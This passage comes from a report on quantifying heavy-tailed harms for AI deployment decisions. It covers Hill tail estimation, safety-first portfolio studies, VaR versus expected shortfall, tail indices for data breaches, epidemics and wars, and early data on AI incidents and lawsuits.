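times that of a single full release. This is 0.73 for an index of 3 and 1.26 for an index of 0.5. If the developer always goes ahead with the second stage, staging therefore lowers the risk in the first case and raises it in the second.

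The theorem leaves out the usual reason for staging, which is that the developer may learn something and stop. With an index of 0.5, staging beats a single release only if the first stage prevents more than about 28 per cent of the disasters that the second would otherwise cause. Finding a flaw early in the pilot could easily prevent that many. A pilot without serious harm is much weaker evidence of safety, because most harms from such a distribution are small. Half of them are less than four times the minimum, while the mean with a cap of 8 billion is more than 5,000 times the minimum.

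Stopping also has to be possible. Weitzman accepted "wait and see" as part of a good strategy where damage is quickly reversible, but objected to relying on it for climate change because about 70 per cent of added carbon dioxide is still in the air after ten years and 20 per cent after a thousand. A developer can close a public API within hours of finding a flaw, although it cannot undo what users have already done with the system. If it releases open weights, it cannot later stop people from using them.

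## Tests of the rule and its rivals on financial data

Financial returns have heavy tails, but much less heavy than those of infinite-mean harms. *Subadditivity Re–Examined* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2005) reports a tail index between three and five for most financial assets, so their mean and variance are finite. Markets also produce a new return every trading day, so economists have been able to test safety-first rules on real data and compare them with the alternatives.

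### Estimating a tail from the largest losses

A record of 800 months is too short to estimate a 1-in-2,000 monthly loss directly. Extreme value methods fit a power law to only the largest losses and extend the curve to estimate rarer ones.

The method starts by sorting the *n* recorded losses from largest to smallest and choosing how many of them, *m*, to treat as the tail. The next loss down the list, *X*₍ₘ₊₁₎, marks where the tail begins. In a power-law tail, the logarithm of a loss divided by this starting point averages 1/α. The Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1975, computes that average from the data:

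$$\frac{1}{\hat\alpha}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(m+1)}}.$$

Suppose the tail begins at $10 million and the five larger losses are $12, $15, $20, $30 and $80 million. The natural logarithms of these losses divided by $10 million average 0.89, so the estimated tail index is 1/0.89, or about 1.1. Without the $80 million loss, the estimate would be 1.7.

A fraction *m*/*n* of the losses lies beyond the starting point, and from there the curve falls as a power of *h*. The exceedance probability is therefore

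$$P(H>h)\approx\frac{m}{n}\left(\frac{h}{X_{(m+1)}}\right)^{-\hat\alpha}.$$

Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2012), in *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity*, use the same curve in reverse to find the loss that corresponds to a given probability *p*:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_p\approx X_{(m+1)}\left(\frac{m}{np}\right)^{1/\hat\alpha}.$$

Jansen, Koedijk and de Vries (2000), in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*, applied this approach to safety-first investing. They used the 13 worst of 804 months of US stock returns from 1926 to 1992, with the tail starting at a loss of 13.15 per cent, and estimated a tail index of 2.6. On these figures, the chance of losing more than half the investment in one month is about 0.05 per cent, or once in 170 years. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, it would be 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

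The estimate is unstable when *m* is too small, as in the five-loss example, but too large an *m* brings in ordinary losses that don't follow the power law. *Selecting Optimal Sample Fraction for Tail Index Estimation*, a bachelor's thesis (Macaraeg, 2021), shows both problems with 10,000 random draws from a distribution whose true index is 4. As *m* grows, the estimates swing widely, then settle, then drift away from 4. Statisticians have proposed several ways of choosing *m*, but none works best in every case.

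Even with a good choice of *m*, the standard error of the Hill estimate is roughly the index divided by the square root of *m*. For the US stocks this is 0.7, so the data are compatible with an index anywhere from about 1.2, where the variance is infinite, to about 4. Jansen and colleagues estimated an index of 2.9 for US bonds from the 16 worst months, also with a standard error of about 0.7. Safety-first results for these assets depend on bonds having the thinner tail, which these estimates are too imprecise to establish.

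### Stocks, bonds and two French shares

The investor in Jansen and colleagues' study maximises expected return while keeping the probability of disaster under a limit δ, as in Telser's rule. If no portfolio meets the limit, the investor minimises the probability, as in Roy's. Arzac and Bawa had shown in 1977 that someone who follows this rule, and can borrow and lend at a riskless rate, should choose the risky portfolio with the highest value of

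$$\frac{E(R)-r}{r-q_\delta(R)}.$$

Here *R* is the final value of each dollar invested, *r* is the same figure for a riskless asset, and *q*_δ is the level that *R* falls below with probability δ. The formula resembles the Sharpe ratio, but it replaces the standard deviation with the distance down to a bad outcome, so a heavy lower tail directly lowers a portfolio's ratio.

Hyung and de Vries took the tail estimates from that study and recalculated the best portfolios with a more accurate formula for the tail of a mixture. In both studies, the portfolio weights varied in steps of 10 percentage points.

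| Riskless return per month | Limit on probability (δ) | Share in stocks, Jansen and colleagues | Share in stocks, Hyung and de Vries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 10% | 20% |
| 0% | 0.0625% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.303% | 0.25% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.303% | 0.0625% | 40% | 20% |

The original method leaves stocks out entirely at the stricter limit when the riskless return is zero. In a test on 546 daily returns of two French shares, it likewise put all the money into L'Oréal, with an estimated tail index of 4.8, and none into Thomson-CSF, with 4.4. Hyung and de Vries put 30 per cent into Thomson-CSF, but this raised the ratio only from 0.01209 to 0.01241. The new formula did not always increase the share of the riskier asset, and in two of the four US cases it halved the share in stocks.

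### Why the rule picks the thinnest tail

When two independent losses have different tail indices, the heavier tail eventually accounts for nearly all of the very large totals. An investor who looks only at this limit will avoid the heavier-tailed asset completely. Hyung and de Vries add the next term of the approximation. If ω is the share in asset 1, which has the heavier tail, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ measure the scale of each tail, the probability that the portfolio loses more than *s* is about

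$$\omega^{\alpha_1}A_1s^{-\alpha_1}+(1-\omega)^{\alpha_2}A_2s^{-\alpha_2}.$$

The first term shrinks quickly as ω gets small. With the US estimates, putting 10 per cent into stocks reduces this term to about 1/400 of its value for an all-stock portfolio, because 0.1 to the power of 2.6 is about 0.0025. Cutting the bond holding to 90 per cent lowers the bond term by 27 per cent. At a threshold of a 10 per cent monthly loss, the formula gives an exceedance probability of 0.12 per cent for bonds alone and slightly under 0.1 per cent for the best mix, which has about 12 per cent in stocks, so Roy's rule selects a diversified portfolio here. The stock share in the best mix falls to zero only as the threshold grows without limit, and at a 50 per cent monthly loss it is still about 9 per cent.

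Hyung and de Vries derive this result for independent losses, then extend the argument to assets that share exposure to the whole market. The result also requires the gap between the two indices to be less than 1 and less than another index, which measures how quickly the heavier tail approaches a pure power law. US stocks and bonds meet both conditions, since the gap is 0.33 and the other index is 0.81. When the gap is too wide, the best choice can again be the thinner-tailed asset alone.

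Some Latin American markets come close to this. Hyung and de Vries pair the US stock index, which has a tail index of 3.2, with markets that have tail indices of about 1.8 to 2.1. They find that a safety-first investor should put only 1 to 5 per cent in Argentina, Brazil, Chile or Mexico. They report that these pairs meet the conditions, but the rounded figures imply that the tail indices in each pair differ by more than 1. An earlier study by Raul Susmel recommended 15 per cent in a combined Latin American index. Hyung and de Vries argue that Susmel underestimated the risk by fitting a separate tail index to each mixture.

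Later work has mostly supported the method on other data. *Limited Downside Risk In Portfolio Selection Among U.S. and Pacific Basin Equities* (Jansen, 2001) applied it to daily stock indices from 1986 to 2000. *A comparative analysis of tail index based safety-first portfolios* (Nommensen, 2021), another bachelor's thesis, repeated Hyung and de Vries's analysis with US data from 2011 to 2021 and got similar results, with one exception. Macaraeg found that other ways of choosing *m* did not change their recommended portfolio.

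A developer usually cannot mix policies as an investor mixes assets, but can make the same mistake of ranking them by tail index alone. The tail index determines the ranking only at extreme thresholds, and the threshold that matters may be much less extreme.

### A test on later returns

The stock and bond studies estimate tails and compare portfolios on the same record, so they show what the rule selects but don't test whether the selected portfolio does well afterwards. *The economic value of controlling for large losses in portfolio selection* (Dias, 2013) tests this with 24 large US companies from the Dow Jones index. Each month from November 1991 to June 2010, Dias formed all 2,024 possible three-stock portfolios, weighted each to minimise its variance, picked one according to its estimated risk over the previous 224 months, and recorded its return in the following month. For a comparison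 based on VaR, Dias weighted the stocks to minimise VaR instead.

| How Dias chose the portfolio | Mean annual return | Sharpe ratio | Worst month, annualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest variance | 6.8% | 0.189 | −88% |
| Lowest estimated chance of losing over 10% in a month | 9.9% | 0.315 | −81% |
| Thinnest estimated tail | 6.7% | 0.154 | −95% |
| Lowest VaR, assuming normal returns | 7.6% | 0.240 | −88% |

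Choosing by the probability of a large loss, which is close to Roy's rule, gave the best overall result, and choosing by the tail index gave the worst. Dias attributes the difference to the estimators, because the probability estimate used the returns of all three stocks, while the index estimate used only the combined return. Scale may also matter, since a portfolio with a thin tail can still lose more than 10 per cent fairly often if its returns vary a lot.

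The evidence for Roy's rule is modest, though. With less than 19 years of data, the standard error of a single Sharpe ratio is about 0.23, which is larger than the gap between 0.189 and 0.315. The winning strategy lost 1.9 per cent a year between March 2001 and October 2005, while the lowest-variance strategy gained 6.8 per cent. Its moderately bad months were also worse, with an annualised return of −65 per cent at the fifth percentile, compared with −56 per cent for the lowest-variance strategy. Dias estimates that an investor with low risk aversion would pay 2.6 per cent a year to switch from the lowest-variance strategy to the winning one, but only a fraction of 1 per cent after trading costs.

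### Value at risk, expected shortfall and coherence

The main rivals to Roy's rule in finance are limits on VaR and ES. In terms of harm, for a probability *p*, they are

$$\mathrm{VaR}_p(H)=\min\{\ell:\;P(H>\ell)\le p\},\qquad \mathrm{ES}_p(H)=\frac{1}{p}\int_0^p\mathrm{VaR}_u(H)\,du.$$

ES averages the VaR over all probabilities up to *p*. For a continuous distribution, this is the average harm in the worst fraction *p* of cases. Banks usually quote 1 − *p*, so a 99 per cent VaR means that *p* is 1 per cent.

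In 1999 Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions for a "coherent" risk measure, which Daníelsson and colleagues set out:

- **Monotonicity:** if one position never does better than another, its measured risk is at least as high.
- **Homogeneity:** doubling a position doubles its risk.
- **Risk-free condition:** adding a certain gain lowers the risk by the amount of the gain.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two positions together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

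ES meets all four conditions. VaR meets the first three but can violate subadditivity, so an organization that sets a VaR limit for each product or department can have a total VaR above the sum of those limits, even if every product or department stays within its own.

Daníelsson and colleagues give an example with two independent assets. Each asset's loss is drawn from a standard normal distribution, with a 0.9 per cent chance of a further loss of 10. The 1 per cent VaR of each asset is only 3.1, because the chance of the extra loss is just below 1 per cent. But the chance that at least one asset suffers it is 1.8 per cent, so the 1 per cent VaR of the pair is 9.8, well above the sum of the separate VaRs, 6.2. ES takes the extra loss into account, and is about 9.3 for each asset and 11.1 for the pair, well below the sum of 18.7.

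A regulator who used VaR to approve two AI products with this pattern of harm would badly underestimate their combined risk.

VaR has an advantage over the standard deviation. *Consistent Measures of Risk*, by de Vries, Sarma and colleagues, reports that most measures of downside risk respect first-order stochastic dominance, while measures of overall risk do not. A VaR limit would not penalise a developer for adding the shut-off mechanism that lowered Policy B's safety-first ratio.

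### When VaR is subadditive

Daníelsson and his co-authors accept that VaR can fail but argue that it seldom does so for financial assets. The 2012 paper proves that if two losses have jointly power-law tails with the same index, and that index is above 1, VaR is subadditive at all sufficiently small probabilities. The losses may depend on each other in almost any way, as long as the extreme ones do not occur in a fixed proportion. For two independent Pareto losses with the same scale and index α, the VaR of the total divided by the sum of the separate VaRs approaches

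$$2^{\frac{1}{\alpha}-1}.$$

This is 0.63 when α is 3 and 0.89 when α is 1.2, so combining the losses reduces the risk, but by less as the tail gets heavier. Combining them has no effect on the risk when α is 1 and increases it when α is below 1, as it did for a deployment split between two systems.

The theorem is weaker if the indices differ. The VaR of the total can then exceed the sum of the separate VaRs, but the excess becomes negligible relative to that sum as the probability falls. The theorem also gives no general figure for how small the probability has to be. In the example with the extra loss of 10, which has thin tails, the VaR of the pair exceeds the sum of the separate VaRs at 1 per cent but not at 0.01 per cent, where the sum is about 24.6 and the VaR of the pair is about 14.4.

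Small samples cause further failures. Banks often estimate VaR by historical simulation, which sorts past losses and takes the one at the required rank, such as the tenth-largest of 1,000. The loss at that rank varies a lot from sample to sample. Daníelsson and colleagues simulated pairs of returns with a tail index of 2 and a correlation of 0.5. With 1,000 observations, the historical estimate of the 1 per cent VaR violated subadditivity in 8.4 per cent of simulations. The extreme value method cut this to 1.1 per cent by fitting a smooth curve through the tail, using the 100 largest losses.

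They then checked 49,141 pairs of S&P 500 stocks, each with 5,000 daily returns.

| Probability *p* | Violations, historical simulation | Violations, extreme value method (50 largest losses) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 12 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 410 | 89 |

Even the 410 violations of subadditivity are less than 1 per cent of the pairs, so they give little reason to reject VaR for ordinary shares. Daníelsson and colleagues (2005) name exceptions, such as a currency whose pegged exchange rate hardly moves for years and then collapses, or a risky short-term bond that pays steadily until it defaults. Harm from a shared flaw in an AI model could follow the same pattern.

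### Whether the measures rank options alike

A regulator would not have to choose between VaR, ES and Roy's rule if they always gave the same ranking. Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing Downside Risk Measures for Heavy Tailed Distributions*, show that they often do for power laws. If the exceedance probability is *Ah*^(−α), then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_p\approx\left(\frac{A}{p}\right)^{1/\alpha},\qquad \mathrm{ES}_p\approx\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\mathrm{VaR}_p,$$

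with ES finite only if α is above 1. When two assets have the same index, all these measures rank the one with the larger scale *A* as riskier. When the indices differ, all of them eventually rank the heavier tail as riskier, provided that the comparison is far enough out.

A policy with a heavier tail may be more likely than another to exceed a threshold only when that threshold is very high. Suppose Policy G has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing more than $100 million of harm and a tail index of 1.5, while Policy J has a 1 per cent chance and a tail index of 2. Policy G has the heavier tail, but it is less likely to exceed any threshold between $100 million and $10 billion. At $10 billion both probabilities are one in a million, and above that Policy G is more likely to exceed the threshold.

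VaR and ES also change their rankings of the two policies at different probabilities. At 0.1 per cent, Policy G is lower on both measures, with a VaR of $100 million against Policy J's $316 million and an ES of $300 million against $632 million. At one in a million, the VaRs are equal, but Policy G's ES is $30 billion and Policy J's is $20 billion. Between about 1 in 88,000 and 1 in a million, Policy G has the lower VaR but Policy J has the lower ES. The theorem is correct about the limit, but a developer with a threshold of $1 billion would still have to choose a measure and estimate the scale as well as the index.

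### The move from VaR to expected shortfall

In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, made 99 per cent VaR the main basis for the capital that banks using their own models had to hold against market risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee reconsidered this choice, objecting mainly that VaR does not capture the size of losses beyond the cut-off, so a bank could take on the risk of rare but enormous losses without raising its capital requirement. In standards published in 2016, it replaced 99 per cent VaR with 97.5 per cent ES.

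For a normal distribution with mean zero, the change makes almost no difference, since the 99 per cent VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the 97.5 per cent ES is 2.34. For a power law, the ratio of the new measure to the old one is

$$\frac{\mathrm{ES}_{0.025}}{\mathrm{VaR}_{0.01}}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,(0.4)^{1/\alpha}.$$

| Tail index | 97.5% ES divided by 99% VaR |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.3 |
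| 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1.1 | 4.8 |
| 1 or less | Infinite |

The new measure therefore adds about 10 per cent for typical shares and much more for assets with very heavy tails. The change was meant to do this, but it also makes the capital requirement depend on the tail index, which is hard to estimate. When the mean loss is infinite, no amount of capital satisfies the rule.

The other objection concerns backtesting, the comparison of a model's forecasts with what happened. Daníelsson and colleagues cited problems with backtesting as one reason few banks had adopted the alternatives to VaR by 2005. Supervisors can test VaR by counting the days on which losses exceed it. Losses should exceed a correct 99 per cent VaR on about 2.5 of every 250 trading days, and under the 1996 rules supervisors start to raise the capital multiplier at five. The test is crude, because a correct model has an 11 per cent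 chance of reaching five, and a model whose VaR is exceeded twice as often as it should be has a 44 per cent chance of staying below five.

A test of ES has to check the average size of the worst losses as well as their number. At the 97.5 per cent level, a year of daily trading data contains only about six such losses. With a tail index of 3, the standard error of their average is nearly a quarter of the average, and with an index of 2 or less it is infinite. Statisticians have since developed better tests, many of which assess ES and VaR together. The Basel Committee uses ES to set capital but kept VaR for backtesting.

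The 2005 argument for VaR is a fairly good reply to the complaint about subadditivity for ordinary assets, but it does not address the committee's complaint about severity. The same complaint applies to Roy's rule in the choice between Policies E and F.

### Applying the methods to AI deployment

A developer can use extreme value estimation for frequent harms, such as fraud losses among users of a public API. With thousands of recorded losses, the developer could fit the tail of the loss distribution, estimate the chance of exceeding a moderate threshold, and check the forecasts against the next year's losses, much as a bank does.

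The same calculation is less precise for catastrophes. Suppose a developer has data on 13 large harms, the same as the number of bad months Jansen and colleagues had for US stocks, and estimates a tail index of 1.5. The standard error is about 0.4. If the harm threshold is 100 times the starting point of the tail, changing the index by one standard error changes the estimated probability of exceeding the threshold by a factor of about seven. Jansen and colleagues extrapolated to a loss only 3.5 times the starting point. They also had 67 years of returns on the same two kinds of asset, whereas a developer may replace its model within months, and the old model's harms may be a poor guide to the new one's.

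Backtesting is harder still, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that an exceedance probability is below 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 independent periods without an exceedance. A bank with a daily limit would need about 12 years of trading days, but a developer with an annual harm limit would need 3,000 years.

Banks also use VaR and ES to decide how much capital to hold, a use that does not extend to catastrophes. A bank that estimates a possible loss of $1 billion can hold that much capital, absorb the loss and keep operating, and its supervisor can raise the requirement if such losses come too often. An AI developer can likewise hold reserves to cover fraud claims, but it cannot use them to reverse deaths.

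## Loss records: how heavy the tails of relevant harms are

No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic or a war, so there are no records of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a tail. The belief that such harms would be heavy-tailed rests on records of other harms that AI could make worse, mainly cyberattacks, epidemics, wars and terrorism. Most of these records have very heavy tails, often with a tail index below 1. It is less clear how far the power law extends, and nearly all the harm in these records happened without AI.

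### Stolen records

Maillart and Sornette (*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, 2008) analysed 956 thefts and leaks of personal data from 2000 to November 2008, mostly in the United States. Above about 70,000 stolen records, breach sizes followed a power law with a tail index of 0.7, plus or minus 0.1. With that index, one in five breaches above a given size is also above ten times that size. A stretched exponential, a more flexible curve with a thinner tail, did not fit these large breaches significantly better. The index was about the same for companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions, and it hardly changed while the number of breaches rose sharply and then levelled off in 2006.

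The data deviate from the power law for incidents involving fewer than 70,000 records. Maillart and Sornette attribute this to missing data, since criminals had infected millions of home computers and almost none of those small thefts were in the database.

They also suggest where the index comes from. The size of the largest breaches grew roughly as the victim's number of employees to the power of 1.3. By Zipf's law, the number of organisations with more than *S* employees falls roughly as 1/*S*. A breach of more than *V* records needs an organisation larger than about *V* to the power of 1/1.3, and the number of such organisations falls roughly as *V* to the power of −0.77. If a hacker who has broken in can take many records about as easily as a few, this is close to the observed index, and the tail is heavy mainly because a few organisations hold so much of the data.

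Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) repeated the analysis in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, using 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records from 2007 to April 2015. The tail had become heavier, with the index falling from 0.57 to 0.37. They also found a maximum breach size of about 200 million records, which keeps the mean finite, and expected that maximum to grow by half over the next five years.

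But the estimated maximum was less than a tenth of the size of a breach that had already happened. Hackers had taken data on nearly 3 billion Yahoo accounts in 2013, and the company had not yet disclosed the theft. Raising the maximum to 3 billion makes the expected size of a large breach about five times as big under the 2015 estimates. The database also gave no size for almost 40 per cent of its events.

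Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) analysed a larger set of 1,713 US breaches between 2005 and 2017 in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*. They found that one in ten breaches of more than 10,000 records exceeded a million records, which corresponds to a tail index of about 0.5. Breaches by outside hackers were becoming larger and more frequent.

According to *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021), Edwards and colleagues instead modelled breach sizes with a lognormal distribution, which would make the mean finite.

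### From records to money

A breach of 100 million records does not usually cost a hundred times as much as a breach of 1 million. If cost grows as the number of records to the power of β, the tail index for cost is the index for records divided by β:

$$P(\text{cost}>c)\;\propto\;P\!\left(\text{records}>c^{1/\beta}\right)\;\propto\;c^{-\alpha/\beta}.$$

Wheatley and colleagues report estimates for β of 0.76 from moderate breaches and 0.3 from data that include larger ones. With an index of 0.7 for records, the first estimate gives a cost index of 0.92, so expected cost is infinite, and the second gives 2.3, so expected cost is finite. The conversion assumes that breaches of the same size cost about the same. However, costs vary about fivefold even among moderate breaches of similar size, and the cost tail could be heavier if a few breaches cost vastly more than others of their size.

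Direct estimates disagree too. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) studied three large databases and reported that cyber risk has an infinite mean and variance "in most cases". It also found that the tail was getting heavier for malicious events but not for negligent ones. An earlier version of the paper found tail risk rising for the number of records lost but not for financial losses. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), which analysed complaints to the French Gendarmerie, concluded that the expected loss is finite. Both results could be right, because people who complain to the police may suffer different losses from the organisations in commercial databases.

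The financial data are also sparse. Of 111,253 incidents in the largest database that Eling and colleagues used, only 5,789, or about 5 per cent, had a known financial loss. On average, 182 days passed before anyone noticed an incident and another 836 before it entered the database. To check whether voluntary reporting had favoured large losses, Eling and colleagues compared incidents from just before and just after US states made disclosure compulsory. They found no strong evidence that it had, though this test covers only breaches of personal data.

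The tail can also change when an organisation improves its defences. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) examined 60,767 incidents at one organisation. The 100 largest took a quarter of the staff time spent responding to incidents. Incidents became less extreme over time, partly because the organisation dealt with lost and stolen laptops. An AI developer might likewise thin the tail with better safeguards, so a tail index estimated under one deployment policy may not apply to another.

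### Attacks with many victims

The breach records mostly describe one victim at a time, but a flaw in a widely used AI model could harm thousands of organisations at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, looked for events with several victims in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Using a language model to sort the claims, they found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. The biggest was the attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Claims do not show the full economic loss, so the researchers measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year.

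The fitted tail index is 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times the size of MOVEit would happen once every 206 years on average. They put its cost at up to about $200 billion and conclude that insurers could bear it.

The 206-year figure is very uncertain. It is the mean of 10,000 estimates from resampled data, with a standard deviation of 621 years, and a few enormous values can pull such a mean up. If the estimates were roughly lognormal, half would be below 65 years. The model also predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, whereas a separate list of past catastrophes includes nine events since 1998 that each caused at least ten times MOVEit's estimated $1 billion loss. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82 per cent of the losses on that list came before 2005, and that victim counts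 match costs only loosely. Both points are fair, but the second also weakens the $200 billion estimate.

### Epidemics, wars and terrorism

An AI system that helped someone make a pathogen could cause an epidemic, and past epidemics suggest a tail about as heavy as that of data breaches. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, studied 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that each killed at least 1,000 people. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so they transformed the death counts to make that limit infinite, fitted the tail, and converted the results back. The tail index of the transformed counts was below 1. The mean of the actual counts is finite, but it depends heavily on the limit.

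Marani and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, measured the intensity of epidemics since 1600 as deaths per year as a share of world population, and estimated a tail index of 0.71. At current rates, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about every 400 years, with a 95 per cent interval of 332 to 489 years. That interval accounts for sampling error if the model is right, but not for the chance that somebody releases an engineered pathogen.

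*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) estimates a tail index of about 0.53 for battle deaths in 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. Terrorist attacks have a thinner tail, with an index of about 1.4 for attacks since 1968 (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007, *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*).

| Harm | Study | Period | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records lost per breach | Maillart and Sornette | 2000–2008 | 0.7 |
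| Records lost per breach | Wheatley and colleagues | 2007–2015 | 0.57, falling to 0.37 (with a maximum) |
| Victims per cyber event | Henderson and colleagues | 2020–2024 | 0.74 |
| Epidemic deaths per year, as a share of population | Marani and colleagues | Since 1600 | 0.71 |
| Battle deaths per war | Clauset | 1823–2003 | 0.53 |
| Deaths per terrorist attack | Clauset and colleagues | Since 1968 | 1.4 |

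All of these indices are below 2, so the safety-first ratio has no useful value for such harms without a cap. Expected harm also depends on a cap for every harm in the table except terrorist attacks.

### How much the index matters

If the margin of 0.1 around Maillart and Sornette's estimate is one standard error, the 95 per cent range for the tail index runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. The table gives the resulting chance that an event in the tail exceeds a harm threshold.

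| Threshold, as a multiple of the start of the tail | Index 0.5 | Index 0.7 | Index 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 20% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.006% | 0.0004% |

The highest probability is 16 times the lowest at a threshold 1,000 times the start of the tail, and 250 times the lowest at a million times. A developer who must keep the chance of exceeding the 1,000-times threshold below 1 per cent would meet that limit with a tail index of 0.7 but not with 0.5. Choosing the wrong kind of past harm as a model can cause a larger error. At the 1,000-times threshold, the index for wars gives a probability about 400 times as high as the index for terrorist attacks does.

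This uncertainty about the tail index affects a chance constraint more than Roy's rule. Suppose gated access leads to a tenth as many serious incidents as open weights, and the incidents have the same tail under both policies. The developer can then rank the two policies without knowing the index, but may still not know whether either meets a fixed limit. If the tails differ, as they did for Policies G and J, the ranking can also depend on the threshold.

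The type of distribution matters as much as the index. Henderson and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution and a power law with an extra cutoff each fitted their data slightly, but not significantly, better than a pure power law. They used the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

Two curves can fit the same loss records almost equally well and still give very different probabilities for events larger than any recorded. Suppose that 20 per cent of events exceed 10 times some reference size and 0.8 per cent exceed 1,000 times. Both a power law with an index of 0.7 and a suitable lognormal match these figures. At 100 times the reference size, the power law gives 4 per cent and the lognormal about 5 per cent. In a sample of 150 events, that is about six events above that size versus eight, which is too small a difference to tell the curves apart. At a million times the reference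 size, the power law gives 1 in 16,000 and the lognormal about 1 in a million. The curves also differ for small events, but those tend to go unrecorded.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, fitted several kinds of tail to attacks since 1968 and estimated the chance that at least one attack as deadly as those of 11 September 2001 would have happened by 2007. Their estimates ranged from 11 to 35 per cent, depending on the tail they used. A threefold range is good for this kind of work, and they had data on more than 13,000 deadly attacks.

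### AI incidents and lawsuits

Existing data on AI harm mainly show how often it occurs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, presents one index of incidents and another of use for 2023 to 2025. The incident index combines media reports, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on banned accounts and harmful content. The usage index combines numbers of users, messages, text processed and business spending.

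Incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew by about 350 per cent a year. By 2025, incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80 per cent. Leaving out any one source still gives a fall of between 69 and 89 per cent. But there are only three annual data points, and some of the counts include harm that the companies prevented. Counts of lawsuits also differ between sources. Trout and colleagues used 173 suits from three years for their index, but they also cite a count of about 800 suits brought by US consumers in 2025 alone.

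Individual users benefit from the fall in incidents per use, but for a developer who applies Roy's rule to total harm, the total number of incidents matters more, and it nearly quadrupled. If incidents had stayed equally severe, the chance of exceeding a high threshold would have nearly quadrupled too.

Trout and colleagues think losses have become more severe. In 2022 the well-known case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements from Google's AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also filed wrongful-death suits, which Trout and colleagues think could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

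These examples do not show that the tail is getting heavier, because the largest recorded loss grows with the number of incidents even if the tail stays the same. With a tail index of 0.7, nearly four times as many incidents would make the largest loss about seven times as big. That is far less than the jump from a passenger's refund to a multimillion-dollar claim, so some of the rise in severity is probably real. However, these are cases that made the news, and most of the sums are amounts claimed. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that their incident data contain no information about the distribution of losses, so nobody could estimate a tail index from them.

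Some uncertainty would remain even with better reporting. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The list of catastrophes that Henderson and colleagues used puts the economic loss at $1.7 billion, while Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions for the United States alone. If the loss from a well-known event is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, a tail index for economic losses will be uncertain too.

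Future AI losses may also be more correlated and more severe than past cyber losses. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Claims from 2020 to 2024 contain little evidence of what attackers or defenders could do with such a model.

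### Borrowed distributions

One response to the lack of data is to borrow a distribution from something similar. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests starting with the failure record of a comparable system, such as warehouse robots that do not use AI. The analyst then adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure *Z*, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, and updates the model as real data arrive. Far into the tail, ordinary failures hardly matter, and

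$$P(H>h)\approx\varepsilon\,P(Z>h).$$

Perrier illustrates the method with an invented business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. The figures below are in the model's own units of cost or time.

| | No AI | AI in one stage | AI in all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Probability of exceeding 30 | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| VaR at 5% | 42.8 | 37.8 | 30.6 |
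| ES at 5% | 50.5 | 44.8 | 63.1 |

With a threshold of 30, Roy's rule selects AI in all three stages, as does minimising VaR. Choosing by the mean or by ES selects AI in one stage. Using AI in all three stages makes moderately bad outcomes rarer but the worst ones much worse, which is the same problem as with Policies E and F.

The example provides no evidence about AI, because Perrier built the heavy tail into the model, with a chance of extreme failure of about 2 per cent. In another version of the model, where each stage moves between working and failed states, using no AI is best on all four measures.

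Some of the inputs are also odd. The total adds a percentage error in the demand forecast to picking and delivery times. Much of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent comes from assuming that AI reduces the standard deviation of the forecast error from 15 to 10. The part of the model meant to represent rare, large forecasting errors has a mean of 3.7, while an ordinary error averages about 8 in absolute value.

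A developer could still use the method to state its assumptions openly, but it would have to choose ε and the tail index by judgement, and those two numbers would largely determine the probability of exceeding a high threshold. Years of ordinary operation might provide a decent estimate of ε but little information about the tail index.

### A threshold-crossing model

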